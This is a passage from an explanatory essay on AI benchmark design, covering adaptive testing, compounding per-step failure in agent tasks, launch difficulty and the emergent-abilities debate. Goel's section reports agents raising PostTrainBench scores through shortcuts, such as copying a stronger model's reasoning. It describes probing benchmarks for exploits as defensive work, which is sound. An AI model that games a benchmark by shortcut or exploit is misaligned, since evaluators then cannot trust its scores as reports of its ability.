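A wide spread of difficulty makes the score rise gradually, but with a fixed number of tasks, fewer of them are informative about any one system. If a system has a 99.9 percent chance of solving a task, we learn very little when it succeeds. The most informative tasks are those the system solves about half the time.

In the simple model, the information from one task is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and about 0.01 when *p* is 99 percent. When the task difficulties are known, the typical error in an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the tasks.

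For a system exactly at the level of 100 equally hard tasks, the total information is 25 and the typical error is 0.2 units. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 6, the total information falls to about 6.4 and the error doubles to 0.4 units. A designer would then need about four times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the tasks is also the slope of the score curve. A test is therefore most precise where its score rises fastest, and a designer with a fixed set of tasks can't flatten the curve at one point without losing precision there.

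The varied tasks are more precise, however, for systems far above or below the average difficulty. For a system six units below the average task, they give an error of 0.5 units, while the 100 equally hard tasks give 2. The equally hard tasks are more precise only while systems score between roughly 6 and 94 percent on them. They may be the right choice for comparing this year's models with one another, but they're a poor one for following progress over several years.

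Weiss and Von Minden (2011), in *Measuring Individual Growth With Conventional and Adaptive Tests*, simulated what happens when people outgrow a narrow test. They created 200 imaginary students, let their ability grow over five occasions, and gave them 50 questions each time. In one case, true ability had reached an average of 1.68 by the last occasion. Estimating ability from the number of correct answers gave 2.20 for a test with difficulties between −0.5 and 0.5, and 1.88 for a test with difficulties between −1 and 1. Widening the range removed more than half of the error, even though the students had outgrown both tests. These figures are for questions that separate students sharply, where the errors were largest.

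Hard tasks are also expensive to write. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) assume that the cost of a task rises increasingly fast with its difficulty, because fewer people can write it. They support this assumption with platform data from the company micro1 on what expert evaluators earn, but these data don't directly measure the cost of benchmark tasks. In their model, a task is most useful when its difficulty is close to the level of the best current systems, so the hardest part of a wide benchmark costs the most and may provide no useful information for years.

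### How adaptive testing reduces the price

An adaptive test avoids much of this waste by giving each system only the tasks near its level. If a designer has 400 tasks whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 6, the 100 tasks closest to the level of a system of average ability provide about 19 units of information, compared with 6.4 from 100 random tasks and 25 from 100 perfectly matched ones. The designer still has to write all 400 tasks, but each system attempts only a quarter of them.

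The tester doesn't know a system's level in advance, so the test has to estimate it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for language models. It uses the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and "discrimination" of each question in six existing benchmarks. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With discrimination *a*, a question's information becomes *a*²*p*(1 − *p*).

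Every model starts with the same question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that gives the most information about a model at that level, so the next question tends to be easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one. The test ends after a set number of questions, or once the estimate is precise enough. In one trial, a model needed about 20 questions early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

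The final result is an estimate of ability rather than the share of questions answered correctly, since two very different models might each get about half of their questions right. So Lewis's objection to the units applies here too.

Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six models, using 61 to 94 copies of each saved at different points in training. They measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 100 random questions and ordinary percentages, the prediction was off by 16.9 places on average. Scoring random questions with the item response model reduced this to 10.6, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 8.7, so most of the improvement came from the scoring. Choosing the questions adaptively mattered much more for the random fluctuations between successive saved copies, which fell by about two thirds.

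The method also delayed saturation. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's percentage score hardly changed during the last 30 percent of its training, while its estimated ability continued to rise. The plain average had apparently hidden some differences between strong models that were still present in their answers.

Claims about adaptive testing deserve some suspicion, because researchers often calculate the benefit with formulas that assume the item response model is correct. *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception* (2021) makes this criticism of educational tests. It also applies to the calculation with 400 tasks above and to Weiss and Von Minden, who generated their students' answers from such a model. The ranking test is better evidence, because the ranks to be predicted came from ordinary percentages on a different benchmark. *Improving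 measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory* also reports that adaptive tests in actual use with people needed half as many questions as conventional tests to be equally reliable.

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation for benchmarks where scores start near zero. If none of the 102 models solved a question, the program can't estimate how far beyond them the question is, so it gives all such questions practically the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the others will soon reach these questions, and the program can't rank them until it has new results. Adaptive testing therefore works best where systems already solve some of the tasks, and they solve very few on a benchmark with a top score of 2 percent.

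Calibration is another obstacle for agent benchmarks. These experiments used short questions, and results from more than a hundred models were already public, whereas few agent benchmarks have results from even a handful of models run with the same harness. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same procedure for safety tests, and it also starts from existing difficulty estimates. The designer of a new agent benchmark has to estimate difficulty another way, for instance from how long the tasks take skilled people.

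## Why tasks with many steps make agent benchmarks hard to design

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. To repair the bug in Requests, GPT-4 Turbo had to find the right file, find the faulty line, write a correct check and submit the patch. Under pass/fail scoring, an uncorrected mistake at any of these steps would have made it fail the whole task. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore raise the score a lot, which makes agent benchmarks especially prone to jumps.

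### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, then

chance of success = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

If each task has 32 steps and the agent is 93 percent reliable at each step, it completes about 10 percent of its tasks. Raising its reliability per step by five points, to 98 percent, raises its score by 42 points, to 52 percent.

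The change looks less surprising in terms of failures, which have fallen from seven in every 100 steps to two. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

*n* × (−ln *p*) = −ln(chance of success).

The quantity −ln *p* is the failure rate per step, and it is almost the same as 1 − *p* when failures are rare. Multiplied by the number of steps, it equals 2.30 at a task success rate of 10 percent and 0.69 at 50 percent. Because the number of steps is the same in both cases, going from 10 to 50 percent always means cutting the failure rate per step by a factor of 2.30/0.69, or about 3.3, however long the task is.

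The table shows what happens if the failure rate halves every seven months, starting when the agent completes 10 percent of the ten-step tasks.

| Steps per task | Reliability per step for a 10% score | Reliability per step for a 50% score | Month when the score reaches 10% | Month when it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 93.3% | 0 | 12 |
| 32 | 93.1% | 97.9% | 12 | 24 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 23 | 35 |
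| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.93% | 47 | 59 |

Replacing 100-step tasks with 1,000-step tasks keeps scores low for almost two more years, because each doubling of task length delays the rise by seven months. Once the rise begins, the score still goes from 10 to 50 percent in 12 months. It then slows, taking another 19 months to go from 50 to 90 percent. This pattern follows the Gompertz curve, one of the three curves that Krakauer fitted to record scores.

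### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a real task has. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used human working time instead. He took results from METR, a research organisation that had compared agents' success on 170 software and reasoning tasks with how long the tasks take people. He hypothesised that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a person would need. If so, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

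This curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own, although it has only one adjustable number and METR's has two. It also predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's paper on the data, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that across models the 80 percent lengths are a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50 percent lengths. All of these ratios are lower than the constant rate predicts, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

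Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the task's length and *s* sets the agent's overall level. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and they barely changed as models improved. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

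This has a large effect on how fast a score rises. The table below shows how much an agent's 50 percent length, the length of task it completes half the time, has to grow before its score on tasks of one fixed length reaches 50 percent. The last row uses METR's type of curve, with the 80 percent length set at a quarter of the 50 percent length.

| Curve | Growth needed from a 10% score | Growth needed from a 1% score |
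|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.3 times | 6.6 times |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 7.4 times | 23 times |
| METR's curve | 9 times | 99 times |

If the length doubles every seven months, as METR estimated for the years up to 2025, going from 10 to 50 percent takes 12 months with a constant failure rate and 20 to 22 months with the other two curves. METR's data therefore suggest a slower rise than a constant failure rate predicts. Going from 1 to 50 percent takes between 19 months and almost four years, depending on the curve. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible. The data can't settle which curve is right, so a forecaster with a benchmark at 1 percent can say very little about when it will reach 50.

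A falling curve of this kind also appears if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, so it doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its chance of success halves every 30 minutes on half of the tasks and every four hours on the other half. It completes 55 percent of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then imply success on less than 1 percent of eight-hour tasks, but the agent completes 12.5 percent, all from the less risky half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

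In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows in general that METR's usual type of curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, provided that tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty. Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate these explanations. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Tasks that take people equally long therefore seem to differ widely in how hard they are for an agent.

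Zhao then used the repeated runs to estimate whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task, and found no evidence that it falls for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, it appeared to rise. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The results also depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for instance that longer tasks are no riskier per minute than shorter ones. AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this preprint, and Zhao says he checked it himself. I would not put much weight on the rise, but the point about mixed difficulty is standard in statistics and hard to dispute.

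Controlled experiments give more direct evidence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on synthetic tasks that supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so a model only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier mistakes had much less effect on models that reason at length before answering. A failure rate that rises during a task makes the jump in scores steeper. With *k* = 2, for example, the length of task a model can handle has to grow only 1.8 times to raise the score from 10 to 50 percent, which is about six months' progress at METR's earlier pace.

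*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure accelerates, but its projections show how easily the formula can mislead. It projects a success rate of 42 percent over eight steps and 24 percent over a hundred, based on an average reliability of 61 percent per step. If every agent had a reliability of 61 percent, the success rate over eight steps would be 2 percent. The projections make more sense if the average covers very different cases. For example, two agents with reliabilities of 99 and 23 percent also average 61 percent, but their average success rate over eight steps is 46 percent, nearly all of it from the better agent.

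### Recovery, shared causes and decisive steps

The formula assumes that every mistake is final, but agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, its effective failure rate per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The agent with 93 percent reliability per step completes 10 percent of its 32-step tasks. If it learns to notice and repair 70 percent of its mistakes, its score jumps to 51 percent, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

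METR's researchers saw this kind of improvement when they read transcripts of failed runs. GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that didn't work, while newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often. Agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out relevant information.

Good feedback may explain why agents did so well on MirrorCode, where they can compare their program with the original as often as they like. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski says that the largest program an agent had definitely rebuilt was originally about 16,000 lines of code. He guesses that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. An agent that could never recover from a mistake would have had almost no chance of finishing a task that long.

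Failures can also have a shared cause. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in 7 percent of its runs, gets every step wrong in those runs, and makes no mistakes otherwise. Its reliability on any given step is still 93 percent, but it completes 93 percent of its 32-step tasks instead of 10 percent. To predict the score, researchers therefore need to know both the average reliability of single steps and whether failures occur in the same runs.

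In other tasks, success depends almost entirely on one hard step. If an agent nearly always gets 31 steps right and has a 20 percent chance on the other one, its success rate is about 20 percent, and adding more easy steps would hardly change it. If each task in a benchmark has a different hard step, the score may rise gradually even though every task is long.

Sometimes a required step is impossible. *State of Benchmarks*, an essay on the weaknesses of current tests, describes a SWE-bench Verified task whose text mentions one problem, although the accepted fix addresses five and is more than 150 lines long. None of more than 100 published submissions had solved it. Becoming more reliable at the other steps doesn't help an agent meet a requirement it has no way of knowing about.

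Because of these exceptions, *p*ⁿ is a poor model of any particular task. It is still useful for seeing how task length affects a score when nothing else changes, and for checking whether a proposed design would slow the rise.

### The cost of long tasks

Long tasks take a lot of work to write, and someone has to confirm that each can be solved. To measure how long the tasks take humans, the designer also needs skilled people to do them from beginning to end. Doing every project in the Remote Labor Index once, at an average of 29 hours each, takes about 7,000 hours, or three and a half working years. For MirrorCode's largest tasks, Adamczewski has only his own guesses about human working time. Test runs are also expensive, since an agent may use hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on one of these tasks.

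Agent benchmarks therefore tend to have few tasks, which makes their scores noisy. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* recommends at least a few thousand test items to detect a 1 percent improvement reliably. At 29 hours each, 3,000 tasks would take more than 40 working years to do once. With only 50 tasks and a true score of 50 percent, the choice of tasks typically shifts the measured score by about seven percentage points.

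Noise can hide progress completely when success rates are near zero. An agent with a true success rate of 2 percent has a 36 percent chance of solving none of 50 tasks. Even an agent with a true rate of nearly 6 percent would score zero on about one in 20 such tests. Running each task several times takes less work than writing new tasks, but it adds little information if the agent usually gets the same result on the same task.

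Designers also have to guess how good agents will be when the benchmark is ready. Burnham points out in the podcast that some benchmarks need six months of work on infrastructure before anyone can try a task. Suppose the per-step failure rate halves every four months and a designer chooses tasks that today's best agent completes 5 percent of the time. When the benchmark is released six months later, the best agent will score 35 percent. For that score to be 5 percent, the designer would have to choose tasks that today's agent completes about once in 5,000 attempts, and no practical trial could distinguish those from impossible ones.

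At that pace, scores on a benchmark of equally long tasks take about 13 months to rise from 10 to 80 percent. With a halving time of seven months, the rise takes two years. Scores are most informative during this period, and a benchmark that launches late misses part of it.

Burnham suggests working in smaller pieces, first publishing a few tasks from the harder end of the planned range and changing course if models solve them. Before building anything, a designer can give one task to an existing agent and see how far it gets. Burnham also thinks a benchmark can be worth publishing even if models already solve all of it, because people learn what those models can do. This is a fair point, but such a benchmark can't be used to track later progress.

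### How low a benchmark should start

Ofir Press advises benchmark designers to aim for much lower scores at launch than most of them would. In a 2024 post quoted in *State of Benchmarks*, he recommends a target of "-200%", with questions so hard that "even if the models improve 3x they'll still get zero". He presumably doesn't mean this literally, but we can calculate what it would involve.

If an agent's failure rate falls to a third, its new score is the cube root of the old one, because −ln(chance of success) also falls to a third. A score of 0.1 percent becomes 10 percent, and 10 percent becomes 46 percent. A single threefold improvement is therefore enough to cross the whole range of 0.1 to 10 percent that El Filali and Bedar took from Press. For the score to stay below 1 percent after such an improvement, today's agent would have to succeed less than once in a million attempts.

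The next table follows several benchmarks after launch. In the last row, task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000 steps, and the agent has the same reliability per step on every task.

| Score at launch | Failure rate falls to 1/3 | Falls to 1/9 | Falls to 1/27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, tasks of equal length | 46% | 77% | 92% |
| 1%, tasks of equal length | 22% | 60% | 84% |
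| 0.1%, tasks of equal length | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| 10%, tasks of 10 to 1,000 steps | 27% | 48% | 70% |

Starting at a score of 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent delays the rise in scores by the time it takes the failure rate to fall by two-thirds, which is 11 months if the rate halves every seven months. The benchmark lasts longer, as Press intends, but scores still rise just as steeply. During the extra months, the designer of a small benchmark may see only scores of zero.

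Low starting scores may be acceptable if the purpose is to give researchers a goal. In *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests* (2024), the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski compares a good benchmark, such as SWE-bench, to a software test that a programmer writes before the code to pass it. The test is supposed to fail at first, because the failure shows what to work on. Press (2026) adds that low starting scores show that models haven't memorised the answers from public data. This is good evidence about the models tested at launch, but not about models trained after the benchmark came out.

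A score of zero is harder to interpret. Every leading model initially scored 0 percent on ProgramBench, which requires agents to build whole programs. John Yang, one of its makers, told Snorkel AI, a data company, that a GPT model had solved a task by the week after the release. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objected that some of the tests check behaviour that the documentation doesn't describe. One solved task proves that the benchmark isn't entirely impossible, but it is little evidence that the other tasks can be solved.

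Shashwat Goel, who also worked on the experiments with synthetic tasks, thinks minimising launch scores is the wrong aim. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, he argues that developers will eventually find the easiest way to raise a score, and that this is what the benchmark really measures. His example is PostTrainBench, which is meant to show progress towards AI that automates AI research. It gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The best agents mostly train the small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, so much of their success depends on finding a recent strong model to copy. Developers can't use that method to improve a model that is already the strongest.

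The arithmetic supports Goel. If a 320-step task has a three-step shortcut, an agent that gets each step right 93 percent of the time has almost no chance of finishing by the long route but an 80 percent chance by the shortcut. A low score at launch may therefore only mean that no agent has found the shortcut yet. Goel recommends looking for shortcuts before publishing a benchmark, by training small models on similar tasks, improving the harness or asking a coding agent to find exploits. He notes that Press's post already contained some similar advice.

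Goel's other objection concerns the filtering effect described earlier. In his example, designers keep only the 30 percent of candidate tasks that a model fails, and an equally good model with independent errors scores 70 percent on them. Goel himself says the independence assumption is false, and the effect shrinks quickly when some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard. If the first model always solves 60 percent of the candidates, never solves 20 percent and solves the rest half the time, it still averages 70 percent on all the candidates, but it scores only 17 percent when it retries the ones it failed. In METR's data, runs on the same task mostly all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that real tasks are closer to this second case, at least for repeated attempts by the same model.

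Press and Goel disagree less than they seem to, since Goel doesn't object to hard benchmarks in themselves. But when a benchmark's tasks are all equally long, starting with a low score or removing shortcuts doesn't make the rise in scores more gradual. Scores on the mixed benchmark in the table rise more gradually and still start at 10 percent, within Press's recommended range. At launch, the best agent completes 55 percent of the ten-step tasks and almost none of those with more than 100 steps. Designers who kept only the tasks that every agent fails would remove most of the short ones and lose the more gradual rise.

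## Whether the jump is in the metric or in the model

Before agents were common, researchers noticed that small language models seemed to lack certain skills that appeared abruptly in larger ones. Some took these "emergent abilities" as a sign that models change suddenly as they grow. Others replied that the scoring made the change look sudden, because an answer with several parts, like a task with many steps, counts as correct only if every part is right.

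### The evidence for emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two meanings of "emergent". In the broad sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because nobody designs it directly. The dispute is about the narrower sense, which covers only abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger.

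Much of the evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers put together, according to Nautilus. On most tasks, scores rose smoothly and predictably as models got larger. On others, scores stayed near zero and then jumped.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of such cases, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

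Wei and colleagues also describe how GPT-3's developers misread a flat line of scores. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The developers suspected the model's architecture and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change.

Wei and colleagues raise the main objection to their own claim, which is that scoring a long answer by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They checked six BIG-bench tasks using cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss fell with model size even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the scoring method was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification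 tasks, where the answer is a single choice. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a formula. They start from the common finding that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, *N*, grows:

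loss per token = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative.

The chance of getting one token right is exp(−loss). If the answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent, then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ exp(−*L* × loss),

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L* × (1 − exp(−loss)).

The next table applies the formulas to five-digit answers with one token per digit. The loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

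| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls fastest at the start, when the share of fully correct answers barely changes. Someone who sees only the fourth column could easily conclude that the two smallest models can't add.

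The researchers then tested this on real models. They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size for answers of four or five digits. But the edit distance, the number of tokens you have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, fell steadily as the models got larger. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. The largest model was also 26 times the size of the next one, so a gradual rise between them would not have been visible.

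They respond to the point about classification by noting that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. A model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49 to 51 percent changes the mark from 0 to 1. LaMDA's scores had jumped on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others).

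They also found that exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on a hand-labelled list from BIG-bench. Popular metrics will account for many of the jumps whatever the cause, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the metrics are responsible. They add that some jumps may be due to chance, since by their count BIG-bench offers about a million combinations of task, metric and model family. Their figures for tasks, metrics and families multiply to about 88,000, but that is still enough combinations for some jumps to appear by chance.

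In their last experiment, they created jumps on purpose. They chose image recognition because they knew of no reports of abrupt improvement there. In one test, small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a certain cutoff rose sharply. A similar jump appeared when networks classified handwritten characters and got credit only for getting several in a row right.

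These experiments show that a scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but they can't prove that every jump has this cause. The researchers say that large language models may have genuine emergent abilities.

A smoother metric may also reward something other than the skill in question. A model can lower its edit distance by learning how many digits an answer should have, without getting any better at addition. The stricter metric is also often the one that matters to users. In the table, the model of relative size 1,000 gets fewer than one digit in five wrong on average, but 63 percent of its sums are wrong, so anyone who needs correct totals would still find it useless. A jump on the stricter metric therefore reflects a real change in usefulness, even if nothing inside the model changed suddenly.

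### Thresholds that survive a smoother metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found breaks in scores that remained when the metric was changed. They compared models by training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

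On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that a model can improve this score without getting better at identifying the right answers. For example, if the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option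 25 percent, its score improves to 0.75, although it still can't pick the right answer more often than chance. In the experiment, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

This is good evidence against the claim that a continuous metric always makes the break disappear. However, scores stayed flat until the threshold and then rose gradually, so it doesn't show a sudden leap. The value of 2.2 has no general meaning, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens. The test with continuous metrics covered only two of the four datasets.

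It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. They may first have had to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four datasets are harder.

Some evidence suggests that models themselves can also change abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time. This suggests that something in the model reorganised, though a change in the statistics of a model's text is very different from a new ability to complete tasks.

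A flat score can also hide two opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose steadily. In an invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard. Over four model sizes, the score on the easy half goes from 30 to 40, 35 and 60 percent, and the score on the hard half goes from 30 to 20, 25 and 40 percent. The total score is then 30, 30, 30 and 50 percent. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict where the total will start to rise sharply, which can't be done from the total alone.

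### Training runs that succeed or fail by chance

Nearly all of these studies trained one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the training many times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data, so two models trained identically except for the seed can differ.

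In one experiment, researchers trained small models on additions with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. If a researcher trains only one model of each size, the score can therefore jump between two sizes because the smaller model fell into the bad group and the larger one into the good group. With other seeds, the same experiment gives a smooth curve.

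The share of runs that scored above 20 percent mostly rose gradually with model size. The one abrupt change came between two and three layers, when successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum size for learning the skill, but successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes.

They also checked whether exact match had created the two groups. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, which is a continuous measure, and still found the two groups.

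To test a more realistic case, they took a 500-million-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most models scored near zero. With 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level with only 10 percent. The same split into two groups appeared in the models' loss on the questions, and a statistical test showed that it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

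The two groups of models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format. Guessing on MMLU gives 25 percent, so a model that scores near zero isn't naming a valid option. The result therefore doesn't show that only one group knew the material.

Under the random-seed explanation, the frontier score can jump even when the odds of a successful training run rise gradually. Suppose that successful runs score 90 percent and failed ones 5 percent. If the share of successful runs rises from 10 to 30 percent, the average over all runs rises from 14 to 31 percent. But a developer who trains one model sees either 5 or 90 percent. If five developers each train one model independently, the chance that the frontier score is 90 percent rises from 41 to 83 percent. The public record would show only the jump, so forecasters would have no way to see the gradual change in the odds.

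Nobody knows whether this happens with the largest models, because training one dozens of times would be too expensive. The experiments used small models and fairly narrow skills, and developers can also give a failed model further training before release. Still, the choice between "metric" and "model" leaves out what the study found, which is that each model either had the skill or lacked it, but the chance of acquiring it changed smoothly.

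### Why a smooth metric may not predict success

Even if a smoothly changing quantity underlies every jump, it may not help anyone predict the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in a Quanta Magazine article on the dispute, objects that the metric argument doesn't explain how to predict when abrupt improvement will appear, or on which metrics.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took up the problem a year later, together with six other researchers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation of a score through its stages:

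1. The model gives the correct answer some probability among everything it could write.
2. The researcher divides this by the total probability of all the options on offer.
3. The answer counts as correct if its share is the largest.

At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage, but only about 40 percent did at the second. The third stage lowered the correlations further. Replacing the third stage with the Brier score did not restore them, even though the earlier paper had used that score to make jumps disappear.

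Scores lost most of their predictability when the calculation included the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that assigns 40 percent probability to the correct option answers correctly if three wrong options get 20 percent each, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets the remaining 60 percent.

The same thing can happen as models grow. Suppose the probability of the correct answer doubles with each new size, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 percent. If the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises from 3 to 5, 6 and 7 percent, only the largest model gets the question right. If it also doubles each time, from 3 to 24 percent, no model does. The correct answer's probability follows the same smooth curve in both cases. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, with a large spread, and that these shifts don't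 simply cancel out over many questions.

Predicting a multiple-choice score therefore also requires predicting how much probability the model will assign to each wrong answer. The researchers think this may be possible but hadn't done it. Their models were also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters.

Averages over many tasks have been easier to predict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews several results. One study extrapolated scores on BIG-bench and MMLU over a tenfold increase in computing, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing that went into the target model. These results make it less likely that models suddenly improve at everything at once. They are much weaker evidence about a single benchmark, where a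 20-point error could be the difference between scoring 10 and 30 percent.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. But the studies do show that a scoring rule can create a jump and that a smoother rule doesn't always remove one, so neither the metric nor the model explains every jump.

### What carries over to agents

The argument about scoring rules applies easily to agent benchmarks, because pass/fail grading of an agent's work is a form of exact match. But a company that needs a working repair can't use a patch that is nearly right, and a smoother measure of the agent's steps doesn't change the point at which the agent starts delivering finished work.

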